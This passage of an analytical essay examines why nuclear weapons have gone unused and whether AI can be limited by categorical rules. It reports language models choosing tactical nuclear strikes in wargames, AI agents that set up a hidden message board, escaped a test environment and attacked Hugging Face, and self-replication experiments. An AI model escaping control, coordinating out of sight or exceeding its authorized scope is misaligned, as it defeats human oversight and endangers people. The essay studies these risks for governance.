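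A different moral rule forbids armies to attack civilians or to kill them out of proportion to the military gain. It forbids most nuclear attacks, but only because of how many people they would kill. *Nuclear Shibboleths* cites an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos with 300-kiloton warheads would kill 3 to 4 million people, whereas accurate low-yield weapons might kill as few as 700. Someone who objects only to civilian deaths would have a much weaker objection to the second attack, and hardly any to a weapon with a 20-ton yield fired at tanks in a desert.

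The political scientist T. V. Paul argued in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that "taboo" is too strong a word, because nuclear powers still plan for the use of the weapons and threaten it. He called the restraint a tradition, which leaders keep to because breaking it would ruin their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. Those consequences hardly depend on yield, but a leader who was losing a vital war might decide to accept them.

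Schelling's focal-point explanation also applies equally to all yields. It depends on an opponent who might respond in kind, now or in a later war, rather than on moral feeling.

| Explanation | Effect of cutting the yield to 20 tons | Effect of an enemy without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Depends on the reply leaders expect | Use much more likely |
| Little military advantage | Use less likely for most targets | Little |
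| Protection of civilians | Use more likely | None |
| Moral taboo | None | None |
| Tradition (reputation and precedent) | Little | Little |
| Focal point | None | Use more likely, though the precedent remains |

The taboo, tradition and focal-point explanations all predict that leaders will treat a 20-ton nuclear weapon like a 20-kiloton one, so more years of non-use cannot show which is right. Their predictions differ when leaders have stronger reasons to use nuclear weapons. If an enemy used one first, the focal point would be gone, but a leader who thought nuclear use wrong would still think so. If the stakes of a war rose high enough, a tradition would give way but a strict taboo would not.

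There is especially little evidence about the smallest weapons. The Davy Crockett left service in 1971, and the lowest known yield in the American arsenal is now 300 tons. An American president today could not fire a 20-ton weapon, so recent decades of non-use do not show how leaders would treat one.

### Wars against enemies without nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers have often fought countries that had no nuclear weapons, so history provides a test of whether fear of retaliation explains their restraint. Some of those countries, however, had nuclear allies. The Soviet Union backed North Korea and China in the Korean War, so Eisenhower had reason to worry about retaliation. Tannenwald argues that public opinion at home and abroad also weighed heavily with Eisenhower's government. *Nuclear Shibboleths* quotes an American official who accepted that atomic and conventional bombing might achieve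 identical military results, but expected a vastly different effect on world opinion.

Britain had no such worry in 1982, when it fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands. Several British warships carried nuclear depth charges south, as the Ministry of Defence acknowledged in 2003. This was close to Schelling's hard case of a nuclear depth charge far out at sea. British ships hunted the Argentine submarine San Luis for weeks without hitting it, so a weapon with a larger lethal radius might have helped. The navy moved the depth charges to ships where it thought they would be safer, and never used them. A taboo could explain this restraint, and so could the diplomatic damage of being the first country since 1945 to use a nuclear weapon, but fear of a nuclear reply and concern for civilians cannot.

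Military usefulness explains more of the American record. In 1967 four scientists working for JASON, the advisory group that later studied small nuclear tests, assessed tactical nuclear weapons for the Vietnam War on military grounds alone. They concluded that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage because enemy troops moved in small groups under forest. They also warned that if the Soviet Union or China supplied the enemy with similar weapons in response, crowded American bases and ports would be much better targets.

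Before the 1991 Gulf War, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to look into nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. Powell wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging a single armored division spread out in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. He showed Cheney the study and then had it destroyed. The result supports the military explanation, but Cheney's request suggests that he did not consider nuclear use unthinkable. Destroying the study suggests that Powell knew how others would react.

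### The same deaths from a different weapon

A survey experiment can vary one factor while holding constant others that change along with it in real events. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave several hundred Americans a story in which al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear bomb in Syria. The president could attack the site with nuclear or conventional weapons, and both attacks would kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional attack had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on which version the respondent was randomly assigned.

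When the two attacks were equally likely to succeed, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. The share rose to 39 percent when the conventional attack had a 70 percent chance of success and to 51 percent when it had a 45 percent chance.

The first figure shows how the kind of weapon alone affected people's judgment. Because the two attacks had the same stated results, respondents who cared only about those results should have split about evenly, but four in five chose the conventional attack. They may have been thinking of fallout or precedent as well as morality, since the story equalized only the deaths and the chance of success. The figure shows how common the aversion was but not how strong it was, because even a slight preference decides a choice between otherwise equal options.

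The other two versions measure how strong the aversion was by how large a military advantage people needed before they would choose the nuclear attack. About 19 percent needed none, roughly another 20 percent needed up to 20 percentage points, and a further 12 percent needed between 20 and 45 points. The remaining 49 percent needed more than that or would not have chosen the nuclear attack at all. If support rises steadily between the last two versions, the typical respondent was willing to give up a little over 40 points to avoid the nuclear attack. This estimate is rough because different people read each version.

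Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear use and that it has few features of a taboo. The second conclusion follows easily, since a true taboo would hold however much more effective the nuclear weapon was. Whether the aversion is weak depends on what it is compared with. To avoid using a nuclear weapon, the typical respondent would have accepted about four more failures in every ten attempts to destroy a terrorist bomb. That aversion is much weaker than an absolute rule, but it is strong given that the choice of weapon made no difference to the number of deaths.

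The respondents' reasons fit Paul's explanation better than Tannenwald's. Most of those who still preferred the conventional attack cited fear of setting a dangerous precedent rather than the immorality of nuclear weapons, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a blog post about an early version of the study. People who dislike something instinctively may still give a practical reason when a survey asks for one, so the respondents' stated reasons are weaker evidence than their choices.

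### Whether leaders share the public's view

The same post raised what is still the main objection to such surveys, that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Almost nobody in either American party was seriously proposing a nuclear attack on Iran in 2011, although some policymakers had favored preventive nuclear war fifty years earlier. The writer inferred that the taboo had grown among political leaders, whatever the public thought. He also said he had seen no evidence that anyone seriously discussed tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, but he overlooked the study that Cheney requested.

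The objection limits what surveys can test but does not make them irrelevant. Tannenwald's taboo can restrain leaders through their own beliefs or through their fear of the public, and a survey of ordinary people provides evidence only about the second. If many voters would accept a nuclear attack, a president has less reason to fear their anger, though he may not know that.

Evidence about officials is scarcer and comes mostly from games and interviews. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War. He found that players worried about retaliation and about being seen as warmongers, according to *Nuclear Shibboleths*. Both concerns are about consequences, which fits Paul's tradition at least as well as a taboo. The players knew that no one would die, but they were much closer than survey respondents to the people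 who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Two retired officials quoted in the same article linked the use of nuclear weapons to the damage they do. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, told the Senate in 2017 that he could not imagine advising a president to use nuclear weapons first, because that would probably end civilization. His reason would not apply to a 20-ton weapon, or even to a 300-ton one unless it led to a larger war. General James Cartwright, who had commanded American nuclear forces, speculated in an interview that year about making the weapons more precise. "Does it make them more usable? It could be," he said.

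### A bomb or an invasion

Sagan and Valentino next tested whether Americans would repeat Truman's 1945 decision. In earlier polls, people had said what they thought of Hiroshima but had not had to choose between the lives of enemy civilians and those of American soldiers. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declared war, according to Stanford News (2017). The president could send troops to take Tehran, at a cost of 20,000 American lives, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender.

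In a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that about 60 percent of respondents approved of a hypothetical nuclear attack that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians. Almost 60 percent still approved when the scenario put the deaths at 2 million. It is easier to approve of an attack than to prefer it, because people often support a decision that a president has already made. When respondents were asked which option they preferred, about 56 percent chose the nuclear attack at the lower death toll and 48 percent at the higher one.

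In one version of the story, conventional bombs killed the same 100,000 civilians, and about 67 percent of respondents preferred that attack to an invasion. Describing the attack as nuclear thus reduced support by about 11 percentage points, while 1.9 million additional deaths reduced it by about 8. The groups were small enough that chance could account for much of either difference, so the results don't show which effect was larger. But neither the kind of weapon nor the number of deaths led most respondents to give up protecting American troops.

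Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, concluded that Americans had developed no moral taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing civilians. If the public did object to killing civilians, a very small nuclear weapon would be easier to defend than a large one. But respondents to their survey barely objected even to the large one, so a lower yield could have reduced opposition only slightly.

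The story also made the choice unusually stark by giving respondents a nearly certain count of American deaths, an enemy who had attacked first, and a strike that was supposed to end the war. Real presidents seldom know any of these things in advance. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticized such experiments for using invented situations without real political stakes. They ran their own during the 2016 presidential campaign, using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons so that respondents had to react to a live political dispute.

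### Later surveys in other countries

Sagan, Valentino and the political scientist Janina Dill later found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. People generally preferred conventional weapons, all else being equal. More accepted a nuclear attack when it was more effective, and fewer did when it killed more civilians.

Other researchers obtained lower support by changing what respondents had in mind. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment with added questions and arguments about ethics and the laws of war, and found that rules against attacking civilians significantly reduced support for the bombing. Support also fell in other studies when people learned more about the disadvantages of nuclear use. A government deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon would hear such arguments from its lawyers and allies, so a survey that omits them probably overstates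 support, although supporters of an attack would also make their case.

A survey in Russia came closest to testing the nuclear category by itself. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked Russians about using nuclear weapons in a war with NATO, including a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths*, respondents would not support even the demonstration. It would kill nobody directly, so concern for civilians at the site cannot explain their answer. They could have objected on principle or feared that NATO would respond with nuclear weapons. The Syrian story largely ruled out fear of nuclear retaliation as an explanation, but the Russian one did not.

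None of these experiments isolated the effect of yield. They varied the number of deaths, the chance of success and the location of the explosion, and a lower yield could affect the first two in opposite directions. A test of yield would offer respondents a nuclear weapon with a 20-ton yield and a conventional bomb with an 11-ton yield against the same target, then raise the nuclear yield in steps. If support fell sharply at the first nuclear option and hardly changed afterward, people would be reacting to the weapon being nuclear, whereas a steady fall would mean they were reacting to the size of the explosion.

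*Nuclear Shibboleths* suggests that the answer might not stay the same for long, because people argue about which moral rules apply. The rule against nuclear use and the rule protecting civilians have usually supported each other, but they conflict when a nuclear weapon is very accurate and low-yield. A strong commitment to protecting civilians could then weaken the rule against nuclear use, because a government could cite it as a reason to use such a weapon. The article compares this to armed drones, which made it possible to strike individuals with less risk to bystanders. Officials then defended as "targeted killing" what earlier rules might have condemned as assassination.

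Paul's explanation depends on how other countries would react to nuclear use, which Schwartz (2024) examined. American officials had long expected foreigners to judge it more harshly than Americans would. NSC 68, a major policy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would probably support a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that more people elsewhere, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just. Schwartz ran experiments in the United States and India using imagined nuclear attacks on Iran and on terrorists with a buried weapons laboratory, changing only which country used the weapon.

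In Lawfare he reports that people supported an attack by an allied or partner country at least as much as one by their own government. Between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use by a foreign country. This suggests that a government that used nuclear weapons might lose less support in friendly countries than officials have assumed. However, none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, and the surveys did not cover the European allies whose objections had troubled Dulles. Officials who expect outrage may also hold back just as firmly if they are wrong.

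*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online survey experiments, begun in 2019, that used further variations of the Iran story. The researchers found no general way that people think about using nuclear weapons in war. Answers depended on context and personal differences, and the possible influences examined included political identity, sex and the desire to punish. The researchers warned against assuming that leaders would follow one standard of rationality or would avoid nuclear use in a deep crisis. The average answer from thousands of respondents is therefore a poor guide to what one president would do, which strengthens the objection to reading surveys as forecasts.

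### Nuclear crises between language models

Experimenters cannot put real leaders through a nuclear war, so some have used language models instead. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

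Each turn, both models wrote an assessment of the crisis and a forecast of the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Neither model was shown the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to nuclear attacks on cities. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. One action, "Limited Nuclear Use," was a tactical nuclear strike on a military target and ranked at 450 on a scale that went up to 1,000.

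Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). Claude escalated to tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. GPT-5.2 did so in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without.

The 95 percent figure somewhat overstates nuclear use because it includes every action ranked at 450 or above, and two of those, ranked at 850 and 950, only threatened attacks on cities. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude chose one of these threats, explaining that it increased pressure while "staying below actual nuclear use." Payne mentions three cases in which such a threat came before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If those are the only ones, at least 17 of the 21 games included an actual nuclear strike, even if all three came from games with no later nuclear use.

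Some of those strikes may have been accidents. To imitate the confusion of war, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one ranked one to three steps higher, and this happened in 86 percent of the games. A model that only threatened a tactical strike could end up carrying it out.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so both sides had a reason to use one. Nuclear combat wore down both armies, but the score did not include dead civilians, angry allies or the precedent for later wars. The game left out most of what restrains leaders in Paul's account. Reputation appeared mainly in warnings that backing down would look weak.

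Several scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. One stated that survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy struck. Another stated that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that, with the nation facing annihilation, "all options must be considered." These instructions partly explain the high rates of nuclear use in those games.

Payne finds in one part of his paper that all three models recognized the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind, but he writes in another that they treated tactical nuclear use as an extension of conventional escalation. Both findings can hold if a model can recognize the line without respecting it. In one game, Gemini's reasoning included the observation that the nuclear threshold had been crossed, followed by "this changes the strategic calculus but does not end it."

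This distinction matters for the focal-point explanation, which depends on each side expecting the other to stop. The models could identify the line, but the games gave little reason to expect an opponent to respect it. After an action at or above the tactical level, the opponent reduced its own level only 18 percent of the time. The fictional countries also had no shared history of leaving nuclear weapons unused. The real history was presumably in the models' training data, but it did not stop them from crossing the line.

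The models did mostly stay below a higher line, between tactical use and all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident escalated the action it had chosen. The remaining limit was therefore on how much nuclear force the models used, and it fell somewhere between a few nuclear strikes and the destruction of cities.

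Payne suggests that the models may cross the lower line because they do not feel the fear that affected leaders during the Cuban missile crisis, or because their training data include Cold War writing that treated tactical weapons as usable. He also suggests that people might behave the same way under more pressure than any crisis since 1945 has applied. The games do not show which explanation is right. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which compared language models with national security experts in an imaginary war between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to the wording of the scenario. Payne ran only 21 games with three models, so his results are better evidence of how these models respond to such prompts than of why human leaders have held back.

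One game shows how a model could use low yield to justify crossing the line. GPT-5.2 was playing Gemini in the scenario where defeat meant the end of the regime, and it had one turn left before the deadline. It chose several tactical strikes and described them in its written explanation as low-yield, "strictly limited to military targets" and intended to avoid attacks on the enemy's homeland. The program's accident rule then turned them into an all-out nuclear attack.

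## Whether limits on AI can be categorical, 2018–2026

Anyone who wants to limit AI faces the choice that divided the test-ban negotiators, between banning a kind of act outright and setting a numerical limit. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, took up one form of this problem in his 2018 book *Army of none*. Its examples form a gradient of autonomy, with no easy place to separate weapons that people control from weapons that act alone.

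In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared weapons limits that lasted with ones that failed. They concluded that a lasting limit needs a clear focal point, such as "no gas", and that under an ambiguous limit, use of the weapon can gradually become widespread. "No AI" would be ambiguous because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and governments could disagree about which programs count. Scharre and Lamberth thought a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible, but that governments might agree to forbid particular uses.

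Most comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons concern other questions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four groups: the early governance of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of these groups is about the non-use of nuclear weapons. Hatz reports that critics such as Klyman and Piliero, in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), object to the analogy because nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy and private companies develop it. Hatz replies that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

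No proposed limit on AI has all four of the features that helped sustain the norm against using nuclear weapons. A nuclear chain reaction either sustains itself or does not. The whole world would notice a nuclear explosion in a war. People remember Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and by 2026 governments had gone 81 years without using nuclear weapons in war again.

### Memory and restraint

According to a September 2026 critique in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, published in Russian by Minval Politika, AI has had no decisive moment like the bombings of 1945, when fear turned into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had recently reported that their models got out of test environments and onto the internet. The reports alarmed Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage.

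The best known of these incidents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing many AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in a sealed environment. According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the agents set up an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They then found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task.

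Even a disaster might not lead to a categorical limit on AI. Eight years after Hiroshima, Dulles was still trying to have nuclear weapons treated as ordinary weapons. The destruction of Hiroshima also had one obvious cause, so people knew what to fear. After a disaster involving AI, people would disagree about whether to blame the model, the company that released it, the criminal who used it or the hospital that had not updated its software, and each explanation would suggest a different rule.

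The critique also questions the nuclear record. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Payne raises the related problem of survivorship bias, since historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear use.

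If luck explains part of the record, 81 years without nuclear use is weaker evidence that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is strong. The record can still restrain leaders, because a president considering nuclear use has to weigh the precedent even if luck helped create it. AI has no comparable record of years without a violation, and nobody can be sure whether some proposed limits have already been broken.

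### Counting operations

Legislators have mostly used a number, the amount of arithmetic it takes to train a model. Developers can estimate this training compute before they start, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A common approximation for a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) that the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text in its training data.

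The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in a law that took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply it from January 2027.

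These laws impose duties on developers who train a model above the threshold, but none of them forbids training one.

The main weakness of a compute threshold is that the link between compute and capability changes. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so a given capability takes less compute each year. If the compute required falls by a factor of k each year, a capability that first took C operations will take

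C / k^t

after t years. The table shows what happens to a capability that first took 10^26 operations.

| Years later | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At either rate, developers could soon match the model without reaching the American threshold. The European threshold is ten times lower, and developers could match the model while staying below it after about 25 months at the threefold rate or 15 months at the sixfold rate.

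The true rate is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. After two years, training the model in the table would take between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Their data ended in 2023 and measured how well models predict text, so the rate for a dangerous skill such as hacking could be quite different. Training compute also leaves out the compute a finished model uses when it runs, and using more at that stage often improves its results on hard problems.

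Two real models show the drift. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Twenty-one months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, whose 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pieces of training text imply 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 did at least as well as the original GPT-4 on most standard tests with about a sixth of the compute, which put it well below the European threshold that GPT-4 exceeded. The comparison may overstate V3's efficiency, since OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models.

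The 5-kiloton ban did not have this problem, because a 5-kiloton explosion would have done the same damage in 2003 as in 1993. Compute is an input to a model, so a limit on it is more like a limit on the weight of plutonium in a bomb, which would gradually stop working as bomb designs improved.

Legislators expected the thresholds to need some adjustment. The European Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it. California requires a state agency to review its definitions every year. But each revision reopens the argument about where to set the threshold, and the two jurisdictions' thresholds already differ by a factor of ten.

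Supporters can answer that a threshold only has to cover the first model with a dangerous new ability, which will usually come from a company spending heavily on compute. The drift then determines how long governments and defenders have before less wealthy developers catch up. By the table's figures, a capability first reached at 10^26 operations would need only a tenth of that compute about two years later, or a little over one year later at the faster rate.

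### Levels of capability

AI companies have tried to measure dangerous abilities directly. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 edition, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

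These definitions describe harm better than a count of operations does, and they do not become outdated as training becomes more efficient. But they contain words of degree, such as "many" and "well-defended." *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) identifies the same weakness in the phrase "meaningful uplift," which companies and governments use for the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon. The phrase refers to a real danger but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

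In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, the highest level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full capabilities.

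The 2025 edition of the framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. When the model reached that level, OpenAI tightened its controls and restricted access, but did not keep it off the market. Such a rule leaves room for judgment because the company decides both when a model has reached the level and when the safeguards are adequate.

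Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved, though it released another model at its highest danger level. According to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Companies can also easily revise the levels they set. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, citing competition, and adopted a nonbinding framework that it expected to keep changing. In Schelling's terms, Anthropic had given up one stopping place without an obvious next one. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

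### Forbidden acts and forbidden abilities

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes one of the workshops behind this effort. Participants named areas such as loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also discussed whether anyone could define and measure a violation.

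Some of the proposed lines are categorical only in form, because they contain qualifiers whose thresholds somebody would have to set. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, would forbid AI systems to "unduly" increase their power, to "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious" financial losses.

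A prohibition can cover an AI system's capabilities or how people use it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the governments it covers mostly prohibit uses, while the international debate on red lines concentrates on capabilities. Officials can test for a capability before a model goes on sale, but they can punish a forbidden use only after it happens.

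The nuclear firebreak is a limit on use, which suits nuclear weapons because their use is rare and obvious. Choosing a limit is harder for AI because its capabilities increase gradually and its misuse may go unnoticed. Three proposals come closest to a categorical limit: keeping nuclear weapons under human control, barring AI from replicating itself without permission, and banning weapons that select human targets on their own.

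### Human control over nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls nuclear command the clearest red line among the military uses of AI it considers.

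The clearest violation would be a computer launching a missile without a person's order. Everyone would see the explosion, but nobody outside the attacking government could tell whether a person or a machine had made the decision. Even if investigators later gained access to the command system, they would find out only after the war had begun. Because outsiders can see nuclear use but not a violation of the rule, the rule depends on each government wanting, for its own reasons, to keep the decision in human hands, as most leaders do.

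Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is a partly automatic system that the Soviet Union built so that its forces could retaliate even if a first strike had killed its leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker would make the final decision to launch, but only after the system had detected signs of a nuclear attack and a loss of contact with Moscow. Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, former American officials who worked on arms control, discuss Perimeter in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, which presents the agreement with China as only a starting point.

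In the more common borderline case, a human formally makes the decision on a machine's advice. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could amplify the blind spots in a leader's thinking, speed up escalation and overload officials with information during a crisis. A president with a few minutes to respond might approve whatever option the system ranked first. An AI adviser might also weigh the options differently from a person, since Payne's models treated total annihilation, rather than first nuclear use, as the critical threshold.

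A 1983 incident shows why formal control is not enough. A Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He could override the system partly because he knew it was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A person with little time and no independent information would still have the authority to decide but might have no reason to disagree with the system.

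Governments could widen the rule to cover this case. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which is broader than the Lima agreement's language. But nearly all the warnings and advice a president receives already pass through software, so governments would have to decide how much human involvement is enough. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control," because otherwise the United States and China could use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

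The need for a definition is growing. The same article cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems even as they agreed on the principle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that this is happening before the safeguards are ready.

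### Copying without permission

The IDAIS scientists also proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This rule is less simple than "no gas" because computers copy files all the time, and an agent may routinely start a second copy of itself to share the work on a task its user assigned. Copying breaks the rule only if no human approved it, and that may be unclear when the user gave only a general instruction.

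"Improve itself" is harder still to define. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, notes that even compiler optimization, in which ordinary software makes a program run faster, could count as self-improvement. Developers also use models to write code for later models. A person may approve each change, but approval means less when the changes come faster than anyone can read them.

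Some researchers think a model has already crossed the line on self-replication. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. The researchers had told the models to do so and given them tools and access to the files. Whether that was self-replication without approval depends on whether an experimenter's instruction counts as approval. The result attracted some attention, but governments did not treat it as a broken taboo.

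Self-replication may give AI something close to a natural boundary. Suppose each running copy of a model makes, without human help, an average of R further copies before someone shuts it down. If R is 0.9, a single escaped model leads to about ten copies in all before the process dies out. If R is 1.1, the fiftieth generation contains about 117 copies on average, and the number keeps growing. The change at R = 1 is a difference of kind, much like the one between a subcritical experiment and a nuclear test under the zero-yield standard.

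R depends on the model's surroundings as well as the model itself. It rises when computing power is easy to rent or steal, and falls when companies secure their servers. The same model could therefore be below the boundary one month and above it the next without any change to its design. No one could measure R safely on the open internet, and tests in a closed environment would only suggest its value.

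Detection is also uncertain. According to the Foreign Affairs critique, nuclear material is easier to track than the components of AI. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the critique, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt models. A copy on a rented server looks like any other program. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The published accounts describe agents escaping and coordinating an attack, not a model copying itself onto outside computers, so a ban on self-replication alone might not have covered one of the most serious losses of control so far.

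### Weapons that select human targets

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Killer Robots and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre defines an autonomous weapon as one that "makes its own decisions about who to kill." The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people. This would be simpler than banning all autonomous weapons because it would still allow defenses that shoot down missiles faster than a person could react.

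The difficult cases include very old weapons. An anti-personnel mine uses no AI, but it kills whoever steps on it without a person choosing the victim. The difficult cases also include drones whose operators pick a target on a screen and let software guide the last few hundred meters, because jamming may cut the radio link. If the operator picks a soldier who then runs behind a wall, and a different person comes out, the software may follow and kill that person, whom the operator did not select.

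Outsiders can seldom tell whether a weapon acted autonomously. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which it said could attack without a data link to an operator. The report did not establish whether a drone had selected and killed anyone on its own. The same drone can work with or without human control, and the wreckage looks much the same either way. The first autonomous killing may therefore have happened without anyone being able to date it, unlike the first nuclear attack.

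Militaries have more to gain from breaking this rule than from breaking the one about nuclear launches. Scharre and Lamberth describe how governments tried to restrict submarine warfare before the Second World War. The rules required a submarine to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking it, which meant surfacing and losing its main protection. Commanders stopped complying once war made this dangerous. An autonomous drone that has to wait for a person's approval loses speed and needs a radio link that the enemy can jam, so militaries would have a similar reason to abandon the rule.

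Some proposed limits on AI already include exceptions. A list of red lines from the World Economic Forum (2025) would forbid AI systems from physically harming people autonomously, "except (possibly)" in authorized military uses that comply with the laws of war. The exception covers most of the cases that worry supporters of a ban. American policy has no categorical rule either. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which leaves commanders and officials to decide how much judgment is appropriate.

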